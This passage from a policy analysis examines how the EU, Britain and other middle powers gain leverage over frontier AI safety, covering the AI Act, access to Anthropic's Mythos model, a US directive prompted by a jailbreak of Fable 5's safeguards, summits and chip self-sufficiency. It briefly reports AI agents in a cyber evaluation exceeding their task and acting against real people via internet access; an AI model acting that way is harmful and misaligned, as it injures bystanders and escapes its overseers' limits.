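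The best evidence of European influence would be a change that only the EU asked for. Harmful manipulation is a good test, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and SB 53 does not. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code. The timing suggests that the Code played a part, though the company had been studying the subject for years. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, but a few months later it signed the Code, which committed it to assessing much the same risk for the EU.

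xAI's partial signature is another likely effect of the Act. The company accepted the safety chapter while criticising the rest of the Code, and it had a weaker record of safety work than the other American signatories. It had already published a draft framework, but signing made it answerable to a regulator for following one.

EU law may also partly explain why the two developers reported the incidents. Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so California might not have required a report of a break-in that hurt nobody. The EU's rules gave the developers a clearer reason to inform a government early. Still, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and both developers also told the public. News of the incidents would probably have come out without the Act, though perhaps later and in less detail.

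The October requests are the clearest case of the Commission getting information it would not otherwise have had. The companies had chosen what to hand over, and the AI Office then made them answer further questions, including what they had changed since the incidents. Their answers aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the inquiry led the companies to improve containment or only to describe it better.

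The Act's main contribution so far may be to make existing practices harder to abandon. Before it, a company could drop a category of tests by editing its own framework. Now it would have to justify the change to the AI Office and could eventually be fined. This is valuable if competition pushes developers to test less, but it is a smaller achievement than making them adopt a standard they had opposed.

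### Will the reach last?

Leicht, who proposed the $500 billion project, argues that this kind of regulatory reach weakens once AI becomes politically prominent. When a subject gets little political attention, a company's lawyers usually decide whether to follow a foreign rule, and they choose the cheapest option. Once governments see AI as central to their economies and armies, they have more reason to intervene for their companies, and a developer that dislikes a European rule can ask Washington for help. American officials already treat disagreements over EU digital rules as trade disputes.

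The events of 2026 don't settle whether Leicht's argument is right. AI was a major political issue by then, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still answered the Commission's questions. Answering questions is a small burden, though. A demanding order, such as a recall of a leading American model, would test the argument properly, but the Commission has not issued one.

Political prominence could also strengthen American support for safety rules. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU hoped this would help its push for a global agreement. If Congress adopted rules like the EU's, developers would have less reason to resist the European ones, though it would be hard to tell whose rules they were following.

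Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, gives a reply that depends less on politics. A developer that sells in Europe must already prepare a Model Report. If regulators in Canada, Japan or Singapore can use the same document, sending it to them takes almost no extra work, while preparing a different report for each country takes a lot. European requirements would then spread because they were convenient, even to countries that had not formally adopted them.

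For this to work, regulators must be able to interpret each other's reports. Christoph proposes a common summary stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. An official in Tokyo could then decide, without repeating the evaluation, whether it was good enough for Japan. Incident reports would show what evaluations had missed, so evaluators could improve them.

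Much of this did not exist when Christoph wrote in February 2026. Evaluation methods were changing faster than standards bodies could agree on them, the definition of a serious incident was still partly unclear, and no system connected incident reports to later tests. Christoph also expects the approach to work best in countries that import AI. Governments with industrial ambitions may prefer their own rules, even if they cost more, so that they can develop their own evaluators.

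The argument is convincing about documentation but weaker about influence over developers' decisions. A Japanese regulator who receives a European Model Report learns what the developer found, but gains no power to delay the model's release. Governments also don't need a European document for this kind of information, because developers already publish frameworks for California that other governments can read for free.

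A common format would still help countries too small to demand their own reports, because it would give them information that developers now share with only a few governments. These countries would need people who could judge the information, and Christoph warns that qualified evaluators are scarce.

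## What have testing expertise and diplomacy won for middle powers?

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety and buys its AI accelerators abroad, but it employs more than 100 technical staff to test frontier models. That expertise helped it get early access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. The EU, which has such a law and a much larger market, had to wait. Two months later, a US government order barred all foreigners from the model.

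### Who could test Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and kept it from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the company gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other organisations it did not name. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them look for flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

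Britain's AI Security Institute also had Mythos, and published its results within six days of the announcement. Tech Policy Press reported that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network without human help. The institute cautioned that it could not be sure Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Two days later the government wrote to British business leaders about the threat.

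Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits access |
| 13 April | The AI Security Institute publishes its test results |
| 6 May | The head of the EU's AI Office tells the European Parliament that talks have not produced access |
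| 11 May | Politico reports that OpenAI is offering the Commission its own new cyber model |
| 1 June | Bloomberg reports that Anthropic will give the EU's cybersecurity agency access |
| 12 June | Washington bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 30 June and 1 July | Mythos 5 returns for approved organisations, then Fable 5 for the public |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants new models kept from British testers until a US review |
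| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has changed its mind |

Neither Anthropic nor the European Commission fully explained why the EU was still waiting for access to Mythos. In early May, Anthropic declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". A Commission spokesman replied that the EU would ensure it had access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

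OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its model. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission and began contacting member states, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Osborne said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". The offer also gave OpenAI a chance to look more helpful than a competitor. Both companies faced the same European rules, so the rules alone don't explain why one offered its model a few weeks before the other.

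Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), who study international AI governance, write that ENISA and NATO received access on 2 June. But Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, describes continuing talks about how ENISA could use the model securely and quotes a source there saying access was not yet confirmed. Perhaps Anthropic had given permission before ENISA was ready to use the model, in which case the American order may have arrived before ENISA ran any tests.

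### Why Britain before the EU?

The Decoder attributes this to the EU's lack of a counterpart to the AI Security Institute. The institute had £100 million in public funding, could pay above normal civil service rates and had already tested at least 16 models, including three unreleased frontier models. The AI Office hired slowly, and its rigid pay scales put off industry specialists.

The EU's law was also less useful in April than it looked. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. That is debatable, since Commission guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, but either way the Commission could not have enforced its view before August. The episode is therefore a comparison between British expertise and a regulator that did not yet have its main powers.

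Britain's intelligence ties to the United States may have helped. Both belong to the Five Eyes alliance with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes a rare joint warning about AI and cyberattacks that the alliance issued on 22 June. A company nervous about sharing a hacking tool might well prefer a government that already handles American secrets, but there is little direct evidence for this. Canada is also a member, yet Reuters reported in late April that Kendall, the British technology secretary, had grouped it with France and Germany among the countries Britain would work with on AI security. This suggests that membership alone had not put Canada in Britain's position.

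Security arrangements probably delayed the EU, since ENISA was still negotiating them in June. This explanation overlaps with expertise, because an institute that regularly tests unreleased models has already had to work out how to handle them securely.

Anthropic might also have preferred to show Mythos to a body that could not fine it. That would explain its caution towards the AI Office, but not why the BSI had to wait, because the BSI is a cybersecurity agency that does not supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. Expertise and an existing relationship best explain the whole pattern, though a single case can't rule out the alternatives.

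### The directive of June 2026

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June it received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

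The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It complied, but called the order a misunderstanding.

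The AI Security Institute had helped to test those safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers. In thousands of combined hours of testing, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Britain's expertise had earned it a role in testing Fable, but Britain had no say in whether its hospitals and companies could keep using the model.

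The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts how the restrictions ended. Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington to lift them. On 30 June, Mythos 5 became available again to a limited group of approved US government bodies and Glasswing participants. Fable 5 returned the next day, after Anthropic added classifiers that detect and block attempts to get round the safeguards. The classifiers probably mattered most, because they dealt with the concern that led to the order. Allied complaints may have helped, but nobody has shown that they did.

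Washington limited OpenAI's next release more quietly. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, says the administration asked OpenAI to restrict who could use GPT-5.6. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations got the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases.

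### Would domestic chips have helped?

The governments that lost access in June could not have restored it with their own chips, because Anthropic held the weights of both models. Even a country with a million accelerators would have had no copy of Mythos to run on them. Moving the service to a European data centre would not have helped either, because the directive applied to foreigners wherever they were.

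A government that had installed a substitute model on domestic compute could have carried on with a somewhat weaker tool. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But the government would have had to trust a Chinese model with sensitive work.

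It could have used American chips for this, because the directive cut off two models but left every installed chip working. Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, more than enough to run a large open model. In a cutoff of less than three weeks, it mattered whether a government could use a data centre without an American company's permission, but not who had designed its chips.

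A government would be better protected if it held a copy of a frontier model's weights in its own data centre, because it could keep running the model after the developer withdrew the service. Domestic compute would then be essential. But the developer would have to trust the government to protect the weights from theft, and the US government would have to allow the transfer. ENISA and Anthropic took time to agree even on terms for using Mythos.

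The politicians who reacted to the shutdown mostly wanted models of their own. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) notes that France's Mistral is the EU's most credible developer, but that its models lag behind American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, would rather Europe build smaller, more efficient models than pay to close a gap of a few percentage points. Either plan could make the next cutoff less disruptive, but Lagodinsky's coalition would need researchers and money as well as chips to train a rival to Mythos.

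### What the British institute offers, and what it can't demand

Developers share unreleased models with the AI Security Institute partly because they get useful work in return. The institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, for knowledge that companies may lack. Its tests also help a developer's reputation. When Anthropic defended Fable's safeguards in June, it mentioned that the institute had helped test them.

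The institute's clearest effects are on safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. Some led to product changes and others to retrained filters. Anthropic said the same month that a jailbreak found by British and American government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw.

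These changes made released models safer, but the developers had their own good reasons to want them. Neither the institute nor any developer has publicly said that the institute persuaded a company to do something expensive, such as holding a model back for months.

The institute has also had a safety failure. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

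On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. "Because they're American companies", an official explained, adding that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Although this was only a request, Anthropic appears to have followed it. The company had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

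Britain regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. The reversal came two days after President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, so Washington may have been changing its mind about AI safety in general. British lobbying could also have contributed, but the White House did not explain the decision. The episode also suggests that intelligence ties do not guarantee Britain early access.

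In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy.

A law could require developers to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, much as the AI Office can now demand access under the AI Act. In September, though, such a law would have made OpenAI and Anthropic choose between the British government and their own, and they earn far more in the United States. It would help more with a developer that was reluctant but faced no such choice.

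Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that security institutes are the best way for European governments to get reliable access to frontier models. The British case suggests that an institute helps, but Britain's access isn't very reliable, because a single request from Washington can interrupt it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the British institute depend less on early access, do more research on subjects such as AI verification and ways to trace what AI agents do, and support British companies that test AI for others.

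They also think Inspect, the institute's free software for building and running evaluations, is promising. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) complains that nobody can compare findings when every team has its own benchmarks, model access and compute. If more evaluators adopted Inspect, their results would be easier to compare, and Britain would have some influence over how they test. Like SEMATECH's roadmap, Inspect has no legal force, and people use it because it saves them work, but its makers did not need much buying power, whereas the roadmap's did.

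### What have the summits produced?

The clearest success of middle-power diplomacy came from the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened, and xAI released a draft. Some might have written a framework eventually, but the deadline almost certainly affected the timing. The hosts had asked for something specific and feasible, and set a deadline that let everyone see which companies had done it.

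The Singapore Consensus was less demanding. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American AI companies and Chinese institutions. They agreed on priorities for research into assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, so even a technical agreement across political divides was useful. It also identified research that competitors could share without giving away an advantage. But the participants did not commit their governments or companies to pay for any of it. Many of the priorities were already popular among researchers, so it is difficult to say what the document changed.

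The international network of safety institutes does more practical work. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have tested models together, partly to learn how much small differences in method affect the results. This joint testing should help smaller countries build expertise. But the network cannot make a developer share a model, and membership did not get the EU into the first round of Mythos testing.

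In November 2026 France sought a broader agreement on frontier AI, the Paris Call. Around 50 people joined the talks on 9 November, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports disagree about the number of signatories because the list was still changing. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. It listed nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

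*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Germany and South Korea were also missing from both lists.

Some of the promises are substantial. Developers agreed to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, stages that EU law may not cover. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would address the Paris Peace Forum's complaint that nobody can compare findings.

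Other promises leave room for doing nothing. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that allows very little could argue that it has nothing to change. The signatories will explore whether a new way of cooperating on serious incidents would help. The declaration sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, whereas companies had a date to meet after Seoul. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, though a month is too short to judge the results.

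Britain will try next, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a deal there to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two most important absentees from Paris. But it normally decides by consensus, so either could block an agreement or insist on weaker terms.

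## What would chip self-sufficiency add to the EU's bargaining position?

If the EU made its own AI accelerators, Washington could no longer pressure it by cutting off the supply. Washington could still withhold American models, as it did in June 2026, or raise tariffs. How much making its own chips would help the EU defend a safety rule therefore depends on which of these threats it fears most.

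### Has dependence already softened EU rules?

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) sets out a trade framework that the two sides announced in August 2025. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also plans to adopt technology security requirements like those of the United States, so that chips don't leak to "destinations of concern", and the United States will try to make exports easier once the EU has done so. The EU therefore promised to change a policy partly in return for chips, but that policy concerns smuggling and resale, not how developers test their models. Mondaq notes that the framework is also non-binding. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, presented the purchase as good for Europe because it would bring a steady supply.

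The framework doesn't mention the AI Act, although American negotiators could evidently get individual EU laws into the text. The EU agreed to propose changes to a named corporate sustainability law. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU's only specific promise about digital regulation was not to introduce network usage fees, which large online services would pay to telecoms companies.

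Four days later, President Trump threatened every country whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. Unless they removed these measures, he wrote, the United States would raise tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. This is the clearest documented link between chip supplies and European rules. The Commission replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

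Most of the later pressure involved trade in other goods and services. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered the EU "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if it rolled back its technology rules (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among them (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

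US pressure continued in 2026. In June, a day after the EU ratified the trade deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxed American digital services (Stan, 2026). In July, the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices the next day (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October, a Politico article quoted by digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) reported that Washington was still refusing to lower steel tariffs unless the EU enforced the act more gently.

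The July fine shows that the threats did not stop the Commission from enforcing its platform rules, Washington's main target. Quieter concessions would be harder to detect. In April 2026 Šefčovič refused to give up any legislation but proposed a "digital dialogue", according to Euronews (2026). That month the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a think-tank report that favours a tougher American response.

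Giving up a rule wouldn't necessarily protect the EU from tariffs. In November 2026, US Trade Representative Greer found that 14 economies had harmed American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The proposed tariff on EU goods is 15%, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). Because Greer's finding was about manufacturing, weakening the AI Act would not have addressed it.

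### Why did the EU delay part of the AI Act?

The EU softened the AI Act in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028.

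A senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the AI Act, according to a Financial Times article reprinted as The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). Five days after the Commission published its plan, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented it to Lutnick and Greer in Brussels, according to Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*. The Irish Times article says EU officials feared that Trump might stop sending weapons or intelligence to Ukraine, or start a trade war, but it doesn't mention losing access to chips.

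There is just as much evidence for European causes. In July 2025, a month before Trump's threat about chips, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) describes opposition in industries from banking to energy. Companies were also worried because the standards and guidelines they needed for compliance weren't ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council's official reasons were legal certainty and consistent enforcement across the EU (CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*). Critics called the changes a surrender to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

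The EU's choice of which rules to delay suggests that European companies influenced the decision more than Washington did. The delayed high-risk rules affect thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers, kept their original dates, and the amendment gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would more likely have delayed the duties that apply to OpenAI and Google. This is only an inference, since American companies also sell high-risk systems. Still, nobody has produced evidence that fear of losing chips weakened the EU's rules on frontier safety.

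### A bargaining example

That fear could matter if the EU adopted a rule that American developers found expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU wants them to prove they can contain a model before they test it, and values this rule at 30 points. Washington objects. The EU would lose 100 points if Washington withheld chips, 60 if it withheld models, and 40 if it raised tariffs. If the EU had domestic chips, it would still lose 20 points from a chip ban, because those chips would probably be somewhat worse than Nvidia's. The EU keeps the rule only if the rule is worth more than the threatened loss.

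| American threat | EU's loss today | EU's loss with domestic chips | Does the rule survive with domestic chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Withhold models | 60 | 60 | No |
| Raise tariffs | 40 | 40 | No |

Domestic chips greatly reduce the EU's largest loss, but the EU still gives up the rule because Washington needs only one threat that would cause the EU a loss greater than 30.

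Domestic chips would change the outcome for a rule the EU valued more highly. To keep a rule whichever threat Washington chose, the EU would have to value it at more than 100 without domestic chips, but only more than 60 with them. If a serious accident made the EU value its containment rule at 80, it would keep the rule only if it had domestic chips.

The EU might also doubt that Washington would carry out its threats. If it weighs each loss by its probability, it will keep the rule worth 30 when threatened with a chip ban, as long as it puts the chance of the ban below 30%. The threshold is 50% for a model ban and 75% for higher tariffs. A government that considers a chip ban very unlikely therefore gains little bargaining strength from making its own chips.

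A chip ban would also take years to do its full damage, whereas Washington could withdraw access to models within a day. Officials who must decide about a rule this month may therefore worry more about losing models.

To protect a rule worth 30, the EU would also have to reduce its losses from a model ban and from tariffs. A European model that could replace American ones for most purposes might reduce the first loss from 60 to 25, and new export markets and support for exporters might reduce the second from 40 to 25. No single threat would then outweigh the rule, but any two together would mean a loss of at least 45, and all three a loss of 70. Domestic chips would be especially useful if Washington withheld models and chips at the same time, because the European model would need chips to run on.

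### When retaliation hurts both sides

So far, we have assumed that Washington loses nothing by carrying out its threats. Suppose instead that it would gain 15 points if the EU dropped the rule, and that nobody believes a threat if Washington would lose more than that by carrying it out. Washington would lose 25 points in sales by withholding chips, 20 points by withholding models, and 10 points by raising tariffs. Only the tariff threat is believable, but it is enough to make the EU drop the rule, because the EU would lose 40 points from the tariffs.

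Now suppose the EU promises tariffs of its own that would cost the United States another 10. A trade fight would then cost the United States 20, so its tariff threat is no longer believable either. The EU keeps its rule, even though it still buys all its chips from America.

Self-sufficiency could even weaken the EU's position. If the EU bought far fewer American chips, the United States might lose only 5 points from a ban instead of 25, so Washington could credibly threaten one. The EU would lose 20 points from the ban, so it would still keep the rule worth 30 but would give up the rule worth 15, which its importance as a customer had previously protected.

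Real governments are less predictable than those in this example. To warn other countries, Washington might accept a loss greater than the rule is worth, and Trump addressed his August 2025 threat to all of them. Retaliation would also hurt the EU, and its members would have to agree on it. Still, the example shows that the EU can defend a rule by reducing its own potential losses or by increasing Washington's. Domestic chips only reduce the EU's losses, unless Americans come to depend on them.

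### Three levels of success

Chip self-sufficiency could mean anything from making enough chips to run existing models to supplying half the world. The table shows what each level would let the EU do that it can't do now.

| EU production | Refuse | Offer | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to run models | Conditions that Washington attaches to chip sales | Computing that an American chip ban can't interrupt | Slightly better terms from developers |
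| Enough to train near the frontier | Many conditions attached to American models | A substitute for countries that lose American models | Limits that apply to both European and American developers |
| Enough exports that others depend on them | Most conditions attached to chips or models | Chips for countries with few other suppliers | Safety conditions for buyers |

With enough chips to run models, the EU could have declined to copy American security requirements in 2025 without worrying about its supply. It might still have adopted them, since it also wants to keep advanced chips away from Russia.

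Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI. Suppliers could raise prices, give foreign customers less compute when it is scarce, or cut them off completely. Switching between suppliers protects against high prices. Domestic compute helps with scarcity, which is otherwise hard to guard against because nobody can stockpile AI services. Leicht recommends two protections against a complete cutoff: secure data centres for the most sensitive uses and a somewhat weaker model from a dependable ally. The EU would need models as well as computers for either measure.

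The EU could also offer to host developers' data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models, as Forethought, a research organisation, suggests. This might help the developers in their disputes with Washington. But the EU could make that offer with American chips, which most developers would probably prefer. European chips would make the offer more attractive only to a developer that expected Washington to restrict exports.

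With enough chips to train models near the frontier, the EU could offer to hold back a dangerous model if the United States made its developers do the same. A government without such a model has nothing equivalent to give up. The EU could also apply a strict safety rule to its own developer, which would make it harder for American companies to argue that nobody could follow the rule and stay competitive.

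Chips alone wouldn't produce that developer, and they don't need to be made in the EU while imports continue. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings. South Korean developers have relied heavily on Nvidia's chips. According to Brookings, Mistral also increasingly depends on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft as an investor and customer.

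A successful European developer would also give the US government a new target, because the developer would want American customers. The US Trade Representative has already named Mistral as a company it could restrict. Having such a developer would therefore make the EU less vulnerable to a model ban but more exposed in a trade dispute.

If other countries depended on European chips, the EU could attach safety conditions to their sale, such as requiring large buyers to admit outside evaluators or report serious incidents. The 2025 trade framework is a loose precedent, because the United States used the prospect of easier chip exports to get the EU to adopt US security requirements.

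However, the conditions would apply only to buyers of European chips. India or Brazil might accept European safety rules to get the chips, but OpenAI and Google would have no reason to, because they can buy American chips or design their own. If the conditions were strict, other buyers might also turn to Nvidia or Huawei. To influence frontier developers in the United States, the EU would have to supply something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, as South Korea does with memory. Even then, the EU would have to withstand retaliation, which the Dutch could not do.

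### How much influence has China gained?

China is a useful test because it has tried harder than any other country to do without American chips, and has had little choice. It is still far from self-sufficient. Huawei's output of AI compute remains a small fraction of Nvidia's, and China still relies on foreign memory and smuggled chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, ran into technical problems, and went back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run it.

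Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are, and the best models are only months behind at cyber tasks. China became the second AI power before it had replaced foreign chips, by combining domestic, imported and smuggled hardware with many skilled researchers.

China has gained considerable freedom to ignore American wishes. Washington can slow Chinese developers but can't stop them or switch off models that run on Chinese computers. But China has gained much less say over how American companies build or test AI. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Chinese regulators can't threaten to remove them from the market.

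China's diplomatic influence is growing, though mostly outside the West. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. The US State Department responded by drafting a letter telling governments that they could not belong both to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters reported the draft in August but couldn't establish whether the department would send it. China's organisation is too new to know whether it will produce safety norms that members follow.

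China affects safety abroad more directly when its companies publish the weights of their models. A British or American safeguard against misuse protects less if a criminal can download a similar model without it. This happens whether or not other countries adopt China's rules, but the Chinese government can't control how their governments respond. Some Americans cite competition with China as a reason to reject safety rules, so China's progress may have made such rules harder to pass in the United States.

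China's best-known recent success in bargaining with Washington owed more to its dominance in refining rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, than to its progress with AI chips. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earth exports. In the truce that followed, both sides suspended restrictions, including the wider American sanctions that had set off the Nexperia dispute.

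The comparison with China has limits. Washington treats China as a rival, so it might be more willing to consider safety proposals from a self-sufficient EU. But the EU, unlike China, relies on American forces for its defence, so it would find it harder to refuse American demands even with equally good chips. China also isn't fully self-sufficient yet, so its experience can't show what full self-sufficiency would bring. It does suggest that a government can do a lot to protect itself from American pressure without gaining much say over American developers.

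### Other ways to strengthen the EU's position

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the right strategy for middle powers depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or freely available ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

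In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast, one company or a small group builds systems far ahead of the rest that nobody can easily copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy expects Washington to restrict foreign access much more aggressively here, because the models would have stronger military and cyber abilities. The best protection for some middle powers might be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. Winter-Levy considers such positions valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

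The value of domestic chips would depend on the gap between American models and free ones. When the gap is small, a country that loses access to American models can run a free one and lose little, so having enough chips to run models would protect it well. When the gap is large, the free models it could run on those chips would be a poor substitute. Unless the EU could also train models near the frontier, its chips would therefore help least when Washington has the most reason to use its power.

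Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their strengths, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". They would share large training runs, computing and testing, while each country kept control over how it used the results. They would also buy accelerators together, keep some in reserve, and make sure their software could move between cloud providers. The EU would reduce several of its possible losses this way without waiting for a European chip.

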